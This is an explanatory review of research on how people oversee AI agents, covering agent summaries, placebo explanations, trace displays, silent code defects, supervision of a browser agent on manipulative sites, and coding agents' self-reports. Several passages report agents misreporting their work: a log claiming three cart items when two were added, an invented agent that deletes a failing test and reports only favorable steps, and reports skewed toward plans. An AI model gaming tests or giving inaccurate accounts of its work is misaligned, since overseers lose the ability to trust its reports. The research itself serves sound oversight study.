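Reward bars and saliency maps explain one decision at a time, while SySLLM, a system designed by Admoni and colleagues, summarizes an agent's habits across 50 games. A simple program first describes the games in words. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then writes ten summaries based on these descriptions, the rules of the game and a list of things to look for.

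The system chooses among the ten summaries by converting each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It keeps the one fifth closest to the average of all ten, because the closest summaries tend to be too general and the furthest too specific. If the record is too long for the language model, the version in *From Actions to Words* summarizes it in parts and then summarizes those summaries.

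The full summary that Admoni and colleagues published, in which a language model describes an agent that fetches a key and unlocks a door, contains some mistakes. It refers to 70 episodes, although the model received 50. The number may have come from the model's instructions, which gave the maximum length of an episode as 70 steps. The summary also suggests that the agent would do better with a wider field of vision, although it could already see everything in front of it. The instructions stated that the agent might see only part of the grid.

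The summary's omission of failures may matter more. The agent failed to open the door in 7% of 500 test games, so the 50 games behind the summary probably included three or four failures. The only hint of them in the summary is that it gives the typical number of steps "when successful". Choosing a summary near the average of the ten can't correct a mistake or omission that most of them share.

A language model may also recognize a game and describe how agents usually play it. Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues investigate this problem in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* by varying the model, the instructions and how they represent the environment.

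To check SySLLM's accuracy, six graduate students who research reinforcement learning watched about two minutes of each agent they assessed and wrote their own summaries. According to *From Actions to Words*, SySLLM covered 84% of the experts' points on average, and the experts accepted 84% of SySLLM's points, with partial matches counting as half. But two minutes of video is too little to properly check a claim about 50 games. The summary of the key-fetching agent contained mistakes, yet it scored 86% for correctness, slightly above average.

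In the main user study, 192 participants watched an agent for two minutes, then rated a text summary of it and a video summary made with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Of these participants, 75.5% preferred the text summary.

The participants then did a matching task that had right answers. Each person received either text or video summaries of three agents, one at a time: the key-fetching agent, an agent that acted at random, and a short-sighted agent. For each summary, they chose which of three 20-second videos showed the same agent. Both groups did better than guessing, and their accuracy didn't differ significantly for any agent. But with the short-sighted agent, people who read text were significantly more confident than people who watched video (p = .0008).

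This result is what the appearance view would predict, but it is one of three, and the accuracy comparison is imprecise. With about 96 people in each group, the study would usually not detect a difference of ten percentage points.

A correct match shows that a summary contained enough information to pick one agent out of three, which may not be much. For example, someone who reads that an agent has no clear strategy only has to find the video in which it wanders around. They can still pick the right video if another statement in the summary is false. The task therefore can't show whether people would notice a false claim or could predict what the agent would do in a new situation.

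Some participants seem to have trusted the text too much. One called its information "objective", and another thought it revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using". The language model had a record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, but not its code, so any reason it gave for the agent's behavior was a guess.

### Explanations without content

People sometimes respond to the form of an explanation more than to its content. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues asked people at a library copier to let someone else go first. When that person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed without hearing a reason, 94% agreed when told the person was in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies".

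Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) ran a similar study with a diet app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. One group saw no explanations, and another saw real ones, including how certain the app was. A third group saw placebo explanations, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

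Eight of the ten people in the placebo group agreed that they understood how the app processed the data, compared with six of the ten who saw real explanations and two of the ten who saw none. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. These groups are too small to support firm conclusions, since a difference as large as four against none would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

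In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked participants to guess, with help from an AI, whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some participants received bogus explanations, which sounded plausible but didn't reflect how the AI reached its answer. They were less likely to follow the AI than participants who received no explanation.

People may follow an empty explanation when they have no reason to question it, but resist one that conflicts with their own ideas about the subject. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) provide some support for this in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*. Their participants underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. If people judge a system by whether its explanations sound sensible,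 they will overrate a bad system with sensible explanations and underrate a good one without them.

The larger danger is that a convincing explanation can lead people to accept a wrong answer. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's decisions even when those decisions were wrong. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that explanations from deceptive systems can strengthen belief in misinformation.

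In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding explanations written by a language model to visual ones increased both how well people thought they understood the AI and how much they trusted it (both p < .001). The increase in trust came partly through the increase in perceived understanding. These ratings can't show whether people actually understood the AI better. *Translate Policy to Language* trains language models to explain agents, using a reward that models how people judge explanations. If people overrate explanations that merely sound plausible, this kind of training could produce more of them.

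### Ratings, proxy tasks and real decisions

Researchers often evaluate explanations by asking people to predict what an AI will decide. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls this a proxy task, because it stands in for the decisions people would actually make with the AI's help. A proxy task forces people to pay attention to the explanation, whereas people making an actual decision can ignore it and accept the AI's answer.

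To compare the two, the researchers used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content was above a given level. The AI was right 75% of the time and explained its answers either by showing four similar plates or by listing the ingredients it had recognized. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In another, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them were given both the AI's answers and its explanations.

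| Measure | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Share who preferred it when predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Share who preferred it when judging the meals | 37% | 63% |
| Correct judgments when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgments when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred the similar plates in the proxy task but the list of ingredients when they had to make the decision themselves. The list was worse at helping people catch the AI's errors (p = .01), so in this case people's preferences in the proxy task favored the better design. Their accuracy in that task did not distinguish the two designs, since it was 64% with either explanation.

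Explanations also raised overall accuracy, from 68% with the AI's answers alone to 74%. This supports the selection view's claim that explanations can inform people, but anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 75%.

The tests by Anderson and colleagues and Admoni and colleagues are also closer to proxy tasks than to real decisions, so their results may not carry over to a busy supervisor. But predicting an agent is sometimes the actual task, as it is for a passenger who has to know when to take the wheel from a self-driving car.

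Asking people how well they understand an AI can also be misleading, because they may overestimate their understanding. Many people think they know how a bicycle works until they have to explain it, a bias psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this bias in people using an AI that predicted whether borrowers would miss a loan payment. They observed 40 people directly and tested another 107 online.

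The AI explained each prediction with Shapley values, which divide the difference between that prediction and the average prediction among the applicant's characteristics. Suppose the average risk is 30% and one applicant's is 45%. The explanation might attribute 12 of the extra 15 points to a bad credit record and 3 to the applicant's education. Characteristics can interact, so the same credit record might add 4 points for one applicant and 20 for another. Someone who generalizes from a single explanation could therefore wrongly conclude that a bad credit record always adds about 12 points.

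People rated their own understanding lower after the researchers tested it. A hard test can make anyone less confident, so the drop alone doesn't show that the earlier ratings were wrong, but it does show that a rating given straight after reading an explanation is unstable. Researchers and supervisors can easily guard against this by asking people to predict a few new cases before they rate their understanding of the system.

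Recent studies suggest that people can feel more or less informed than they are. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) gave people several kinds of explanation for loan decisions. One kind was counterfactual, describing what would have to be different for the AI to give another answer. People said they understood these less well than explanations based on the applicant's characteristics (p = .02).

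Yet *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found that counterfactual explanations could improve understanding. Participants estimated both the correct value and the AI's prediction, then received feedback and, in most groups, an explanation. Compared with no explanation, only counterfactuals that gave a range of values, rather than a single one, significantly improved both people's understanding of the AI and the trust they showed in it. So an explanation that people find awkward may still teach them something, depending on its form.

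### Making errors cheaper to find

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that many of the disappointing results may have occurred because checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. If an AI estimates the calories in a meal by listing estimates for each ingredient, someone who checks every ingredient might as well have estimated the calories without the AI, and accepting the answer is much easier.

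In its simplest form, this account predicts that a person will check an answer when

$$p \times v > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the answer is wrong, $v$ is what the person gains by correcting it and $c$ is the cost of checking. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes $c$ small enough to tip the balance. The account treats overreliance as a choice that people make about where to spend effort, so it should respond to changes in cost and reward.

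Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find the correct one of four maze exits with help from an AI that was usually right about 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

The highlighted path didn't noticeably reduce overreliance in small or medium mazes. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the path accepted significantly fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall. Finding the exit unaided in mazes that large took a lot of work, and following the highlighted path took much less.

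Written directions such as "left, up, right, up" contained the same information as the highlighted path. But people who received them accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the path, and about as many as people who received no explanation. This counts against a general placebo effect, which would have made people with written directions more trusting than people with no explanation. It also suggests that a text summary may fail to improve accuracy simply because readers have to match it to what they see.

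The explanation that made mistakes most obvious turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. But software that can reliably detect such crossings could reject the answer without a person's help, so the ordinary highlighted path is a better model for an agent whose mistakes only a human can recognize.

In a study with 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. If an AI is wrong a fifth of the time, checking its answers gains a person an average of up to 10 cents per maze with the 50-cent bonus and 0.2 cents with the one-cent bonus. The same calculation suggests that people will check less as agents improve. If the AI is wrong only once in 100 mazes, checking gains at most half a cent per maze on average, even with the 50-cent bonus. Checking less may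 then be sensible for the person using the AI, but not for someone else who would be harmed by a rare mistake.

Explanations also had an unusual advantage in these studies, because every wrong answer came with a visibly wrong path and participants had practiced on mazes with feedback. A saliency map is harder to check, since an agent can look at the right object and still choose the wrong action. Reward bars may even look reassuring when the agent's estimates are wrong. For example, the corridor robot's bars would show almost no risk of a collision as it drove towards the glass door. Studies of software-agent traces test the same account on work where errors are harder to see.

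The obvious way to make text summaries easier to check is to attach evidence to each claim. Admoni and colleagues propose pairing each pattern in a summary with clips of the agent showing it. A building manager who reads that the corridor robot gives way late could then watch three examples in under a minute. She should also watch a few passes picked at random, because clips chosen to illustrate the claim would look convincing even if the robot usually gave way early.

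## How well people find errors in the traces of software agents

Errors in a software agent's trace are seldom as obvious as those in the maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where every wrong answer came with a path that ran through a wall. If an agent copies the wrong ticket price from a web page, its trace shows a real page, a plausible price and correct arithmetic.

Traces are also long. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh (2026) for the research institute Data & Society, describes a test in which five cooperating agents had to name the two cities, among US presidents' birthplaces, that lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to reach an answer. Coding agents leave even longer traces, averaging 35,664 lines each in the 3,973 logs that Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026) analyzed in *Graphectory Viewer*.

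*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped or gave up on reading the reasoning their agents displayed because it was too long or took too much time. One worried that following it closely would mean becoming "more of a maintainer of AI" than a user.

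### Pizza, tuna and aquarium passes

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first observed 12 people using Magentic-UI, an experimental system in which an agent works in a web browser while its user watches, edits its plan or takes over. All 12 worked for a large technology company and were familiar with agents. Each ran three tasks at once: adding a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart, listing every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and working out how much a family of four would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets for four visits.

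The person and the agent together got the pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipes in five of ten and the aquarium savings in ten of twelve. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

The one failed pizza order also included garlic puffs and fries. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the user believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two.

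In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents pay different prices. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

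Ten wrong answers out of twelve is an imperfect measure of how well people check, because a user who spots a mistake still has to get it fixed. The two people who asked for resident prices never got them. Others had doubts but didn't pursue them. One saw that the agent wasn't on the official website, said this defeated the purpose, and trusted it anyway. The right answer was also somewhat unclear because ticket prices changed from day to day, and the three people who noticed wanted to handle this differently, such as by using the average price or only weekend prices.

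### Shorter versions of the trace

Users found the full trace repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation display gave a short written account with links to screenshots. A checklist, which the researchers call a specification, listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a museum member would bring no guests. The researchers made all three by hand from the agent's trace and kept its mistakes.

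Twelve people, eight of them from the earlier study, then judged nine finished answers. They saw two wrong answers and one right answer with each display, and could open the full trace at any time.

| Display | Correct about wrong answers | Correct about right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

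The figures for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. Even if these judgments were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the flowchart and the checklist about 14% of the time. A bigger problem is that each display came with its own tasks, so the two wrong answers shown with the flowchart may have been harder to catch.

The checklist may also have helped partly because it was awkward to use. People spent about a third longer with it and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some complained that it was disconnected from the agent's actions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this discomfort could make people think harder.

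Participants' written explanations are more informative than these percentages. Six of the 12 justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

Judging work by its plan works less well for agents than for colleagues, who often do a job well if they plan it well. A flowchart of the aquarium task might show the agent opening a website, looking up prices, multiplying by four and comparing the totals. A careful person would take the same steps, but the chart would look identical whether the agent had read the youth price or made it up.

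Suppose that half of an agent's answers are right, and that the process looks sensible for 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones. After seeing a sensible process, the chance that the answer is right is

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{sensible}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.85 \times 0.5} \approx 0.53$$

A reader who goes through every step still learns almost nothing about whether the answer is right. The steps would be much stronger evidence if wrong answers usually came from foolish plans.

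People sometimes find errors in a software agent's trace. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required. Seeing the process can therefore help people notice a missing step, but it helps much less when the agent took the step and got it wrong.

A trace also can't easily show what the agent failed to find or never looked for. Several participants valued the list of assumptions because it pointed to other choices the agent could have made. One preferred the checklist because "it showed what it seemed to be unable to find", while the other two displays suggested unwarranted confidence in the result.

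### More confidence, no more errors caught

In their last experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new people each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong, and people had about five minutes to judge each one.

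The researchers report their results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. It includes a correction because small samples tend to exaggerate such differences:

$$g = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}}}{s}\left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_{\text{new}} + n_{\text{old}} - 2) - 1}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the two groups combined, and each $n$ is a number of judgments. For example, when people accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.82 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.64 with the old one. The difference of 1.18 points is about 0.88 standard deviations, and the correction for 11 judgments in each group lowers $g$ to about 0.85. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The table's rows for all answers use a version of $g$ for people who tried both interfaces.

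| Outcome | Old interface | New interface | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | about −1.5 to 0.1 |
| Confidence, all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | about 0 to 1.9 |

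The conclusion that people found errors faster is based on the third row. They took about 41 seconds less, but the interval for that difference includes zero, and the comparison excludes the errors they missed.

The small rise in accuracy is even less encouraging than it looks, because the published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The whole improvement came from judgments of right answers, of which people rejected two with the old interface and none with the new one.

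Confidence also became less informative. With the old interface, people who accepted an answer rated their confidence 5.05 on average when it was right and 3.64 when it was wrong. With the new one, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82. A manager could have used low confidence to choose which accepted answers to recheck, but only with the old interface. These averages come from different mixes of people and tasks, so the contrast might shrink in a larger study.

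Twelve participants are enough to discover that a problem exists but too few to measure how common it is. If a difficulty affects one user in five, at least one of 12 participants has a 93% chance of running into it. But catching 13 of 24 errors is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 72%, and that range assumes that each judgment is independent.

With 12 people trying both interfaces, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Detecting a difference of 0.18 standard deviations with the same probability would take roughly 240 people, so the new interface might improve accuracy by an amount too small for this experiment to detect reliably. The experiment shows that people with experience of agents can miss errors while feeling fairly sure, even when they have the full trace.

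Participants may be worse at finding errors outside the study. Many used the browser to redo the task themselves, and several said they wouldn't normally go to that much trouble. Redoing the task may also have hidden differences between the interfaces.

### Finding facts and feeling informed

Other new interfaces have produced much better results, but on different questions. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested a dashboard for agents that run for hours. Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two traces, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. They got 93% right with the new dashboard and 80% with an existing one, and took 90 seconds per question instead of 145.

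Part of the accuracy gap comes from one person who scored 50% with the existing dashboard. Without that score, the dashboard's average would be about 84%. The gain in speed appeared for all five question types, so it is less likely to depend on one person.

Jyu and colleagues report a larger improvement from turning each log into a graph of the agent's actions. Five people searched sets of 25 logs for one with a particular feature, such as a command repeated at least 20 times. They succeeded in 21 of 25 attempts with the graphs and in 2 of 25 with a text viewer. But everyone used the text viewer first, and the researchers acknowledge that their choice of tasks may favor visual search.

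Finding things matters, because someone who can't find where an agent changed a file can't check the change. But a quiz tells people what to look for, and Zhao and colleagues even told them which part of the interface to look in. Most of the aquarium users could probably have found out whether the agent had read the youth price or estimated it if someone had asked them, but it was hard to think of the question themselves.

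Feeling well informed about an agent's work is also different from finding errors in it. In *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 14 researchers reviewed work that agents had done on the researchers' own topics. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items each, including papers, hypotheses and experiments. The Atlas interface displays a run as a tree, with branches for the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. Each researcher reviewed one run in Atlas and another in an ordinary workspace with a chat window and a document viewer.

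People gave a median rating of 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the ordinary workspace for how well they could see what the agent had decided and why (p = .0002). Median workload was 8.8 out of 20 with Atlas and 12.0 with the ordinary workspace. The ordinary workspace also listed the directions that the agent had abandoned, but people had trouble finding them in a long log. Atlas's better arrangement of the same information clearly made it easier to use.

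All 14 researchers also felt more confident about what to do next. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues were worried about a different kind of confidence, and asked people how sure they were that an answer was right. Someone who has seen five abandoned ideas can reasonably feel better prepared to choose the next experiment, whether or not the last experiment was sound. Some participants found the two interfaces equally useful for judging whether the findings addressed the research question.

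Suh and colleagues say that their study doesn't show that Atlas makes checking more accurate. One promising case came from a week in which six of the participants used it freely. A chat summary had led one of them to think that an experiment had worked, but the tree showed that the agent had never obtained the intended dataset. To learn how often Atlas helps in this way, researchers would have to plant errors and count how many of them people find.

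### Code that passes its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a coding agent's work. Their 36 participants each used the agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it failed the supplied tests, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the tests but broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case. The instructions warned everyone that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

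People fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The share fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so 39% isn't a general estimate of how often programmers catch such defects. Better programmers caught more of them, but people who often used agents did no better than people who rarely did.

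Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% after seeing their results from those tasks, although practice may explain some of the improvement. Their average confidence hardly changed (4.17 before and 4.09 after), so they were no better at knowing when they had missed a defect.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked better indicated whether they had fixed a defect than their ratings of how sure they were. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher (out of 5) on the task where they succeeded. The ratings were useful only for comparing one person's tasks with each other, because people who gave themselves high ratings in general were not more thorough than others.

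When people fixed a defect, they spent 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% when they missed it, perhaps because they were reading the code or thinking about unusual cases. They also took longer, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. An employer who measures oversight by counting clicks and messages could therefore reward people who miss defects.

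A visible failure seemed to make people more careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and there was no overall difference between defects that came before a visible failure and those that came after one. Still, the result suggests that people may be less likely to check agents that are usually right, because they see few failures to remind them.

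### Supervising an agent while it works

Checking a finished trace is too late if the agent has already bought something or given away personal data. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied supervision during the task on websites designed to manipulate users. They built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one trick, such as a box already checked to share the user's data or an extra item slipped into the cart.

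Each of 22 people used eight of the sites themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, on the other eight. To supervise, they watched a recording of the agent. They could pause the recording, approve by letting it play, or object by skipping the rest.

Tang and colleagues' figures show that people fell for the trick less often when they supervised the agent than when they worked on their own in ten of the 16 tasks. In four tasks nobody fell for it either way, and in two people did worse as supervisors. However, Tang and colleagues write that supervising helped in 14 tasks. Averaged over all the tasks, people avoided the trick 85% of the time as supervisors and 72% of the time on their own. Only about 11 people did each task each way, so one person can change a task's result by about nine percentage points.

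The agent was responsible for some of this success. When the researchers tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask its user about the other five. Those five tasks are the best test of human judgment. On average, supervisors avoided the trick in 54% of them, compared with 33% for people working alone. Supervisors therefore let the agent go ahead nearly half the time, even though they had the chance to refuse.

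Supervisors often stopped a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. These stops counted as avoiding the trick even if the supervisor hadn't noticed it. Every site in the experiment was manipulative, which made stopping at anything odd a good strategy, so the results can't show how many honest purchases the same supervisors would have blocked.

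Supervision also narrowed people's attention. They said they noticed nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. The difference is small, but their comments also suggest narrower attention. Several had looked only at the product the agent chose. One said, "I did not even see other ones", and another realized only on returning to the site that the agent might have picked a smaller trash bag than they wanted.

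The display probably contributed. It showed the agent's written plan beside its actions, and eight people said they switched between the two and missed things. Thirteen had to guess why the agent made a choice, for example by assuming it had picked the cheapest product. The recording may have made the narrowing worse, because viewers couldn't open another tab or scroll down to see what the agent had ignored.

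### Right answers from the wrong method

Researchers who plant errors have to decide in advance what counts as a mistake. Passi and Singh spent time in a computational biology laboratory where scientists were working this out as they tested agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The correct method is to average each fly's speed and then average those values across the group.

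The agent produced a tidy file with numbers within the range the scientists had set for a correct answer. The scientists did not notice that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group until they reviewed its method. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same method could have given a badly wrong answer with another set of flies.

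This case shows the risk of judging agents only by their results, since the numbers were acceptable but the method was wrong. The agent's work would have passed a check that the averages were in the expected range. Checking that it had averaged each fly separately would have caught the problem, but only if somebody had thought to include that requirement. A reviewer who looks only at plans will miss other errors, such as the one in the aquarium task, where the plan was reasonable but the agent got a detail wrong.

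People can also check a method without reading the whole log. In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over time. A walking fly alternates these legs, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has gone wrong early in the analysis, and anyone who knows how flies walk can see it in a few seconds.

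Some errors don't show in the plot. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot looks plausible. Someone could catch this error by comparing a few labels with the video at the exact moments when a foot touches down.

A check is useful if faulty work would fail it. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people often ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect. Running a billing program on an ordinary bill, for instance, doesn't test how it handles refunds. Choosing a better test requires knowledge of the subject, which may be why programming skill, but not experience with agents, predicted success in their experiment.

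Developers also try to prevent errors before there is a trace to read. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) set limits on their agents in advance and planned the work with them, as well as monitoring them and reviewing the results. Limits are attractive because nobody has to notice a forbidden action if the software blocks it. Passi and Singh point out, however, that a user who spells out every detail of the method loses much of the benefit of delegating.

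People can't review everything this carefully, so they need to know which work to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems that needed different amounts of human review to reach the same reliability target of 76%. Although their accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

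Software can take over some of the routine checking. Zhao and colleagues had a language model audit the work of small agents that were supposed to produce 15 files from one synthetic patient's medical chart. After one audit, one agent's completion rate rose from 44% to 78%. But the scoring program checked only whether the files existed, so an agent that filled all 15 with wrong information would have received full marks.

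## What the agent's own report leaves out

People who don't have time to read a trace usually judge a coding agent by the message it writes when it finishes. The agent therefore affects how its own work is presented, whereas a robot has no control over the angle from which people film it. Training on human ratings can influence how the agent writes that message.

An agent's report can also repeat a mistake from its work. If the agent misreads an error message as a success, it will stop working and report that it solved the problem. A recording of its screen would still show the error message.

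Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared what agents planned, did and reported in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, or individual actions such as opening a file or running a command. The log of these calls can be used to check the plan and closing report, which the agent writes itself.

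Plans and reports are prose, so the researchers used a language model to pick out the planned steps and the claims. They then sorted the steps, claims and logged actions into six types, including reading, writing (any edit to a file) and executing a command.

### Four measures

In an invented example, a developer asks an agent to fix the date on a company's invoices. The agent plans to read the code, correct the date and run the tests. It takes the ten actions below, then reports, "I read the invoice code, corrected the date and ran the tests."

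| Step | Action | Type | In the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests (one fails) | Execute | Yes |
| 2 | Open the invoice file | Read | Yes |
| 3 | Open the date file | Read | No |
| 4 | Open the test file | Read | No |
| 5 | Edit the date file | Write | Yes |
| 6 | Reopen the date file | Read | No |
| 7 | Edit the date file again | Write | No |
| 8 | Open the settings | Read | No |
| 9 | Delete the failing test | Write | No |
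| 10 | Edit the invoice file | Write | No |

Each claim matches something the agent did. But the agent ran the tests before it changed anything, and later deleted the one that failed.

*Omission* is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

$$\text{Omission} = 1 - \frac{\text{actions matched by a claim}}{\text{actions in the log}}$$

Here three of the ten actions have a matching claim, so omission is 0.7.

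*Recoverability* measures how well someone could rebuild the log from the report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave each report to a language model and asked it to list the types of action the report implied. If $m$ items on a list of $g$ items match the log, which has $n$ actions, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{g + n}$$

From the invoice report, the model would probably list one read, one write and one execute. All three would be correct, so the score would be 6/13, or 0.46.

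*Divergence* measures how far the agent departed from its plan. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in two lists, even if other steps come in between. For a plan $P$ and a log $L$,

$$\text{Divergence} = 1 - \frac{\text{LCS}(P, L)}{|P|}$$

where $|P|$ is the number of planned steps. The plan was read, write, execute. The log contains a read followed by a write, but no execute after them, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

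*Repair* measures whether the report $R$ is closer to the plan than to the log:

$$\text{Repair} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R, P) - \text{LCS}(R, L)}{|R|}$$

A positive repair score means the report is closer to the plan than to the log. The invoice report has the same three steps as the plan, in the same order, but only two of them appear in that order in the log, so its score is (3 − 2)/3, or 0.33. Anyone who reads the report will assume that the tests came last.

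### One action in eleven

On average, reports referred to 9.4% of the logged actions. Average recoverability was 0.20, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe as about a fifth of the log. The true share may be smaller, because a list of only correct items scores 0.20 if it covers just 11% of the log.

Both results mostly reflect how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, and the method matches each claim to at most one action. "Updated all twelve translation files" would therefore count as mentioning one action and omitting eleven. Four accurate claims would still omit 93% of 59 actions, close to the median omission of 95%. A correct list of four actions would score 0.13 for recoverability, close to the median of 0.14. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich rejected a similar formula for repair because it penalizes short reports, but they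 used one for recoverability.

The recovery test also had no human readers. The researchers told the model not to add actions that a competent agent would plausibly have taken, but a developer who reads "fixed the login bug" may well assume that the agent tested the fix.

Low coverage in the agent's report was only a weak sign that the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where this happened. The paper's abstract describes this as no difference, although the difference was statistically significant.

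### Leaning toward the plan

Agents abandoned about 28% of their planned steps, but this didn't make developers more likely to correct the agents' code later. Reports also weren't generally closer to the plan than to the log. Repair, which measures this difference, had a median of zero and was positive in 39% of the 2,327 sessions that had a plan, a log and a report.

However, repair rose with divergence (a correlation of 0.55). Reports tended to be closer to the log when agents followed their plans exactly, and closer to the plan when agents departed furthest from it. The appearance view predicts this pattern.

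Part of this correlation is built into the formulas. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, the log contains every planned step in order, so any series of steps that the report shares with the plan also appears in the log. Repair then can't be above zero, whatever the agent writes. As divergence grows, so does the highest possible repair score:

$$\text{Repair} \le \frac{|P|}{|R|} \times \text{Divergence}$$

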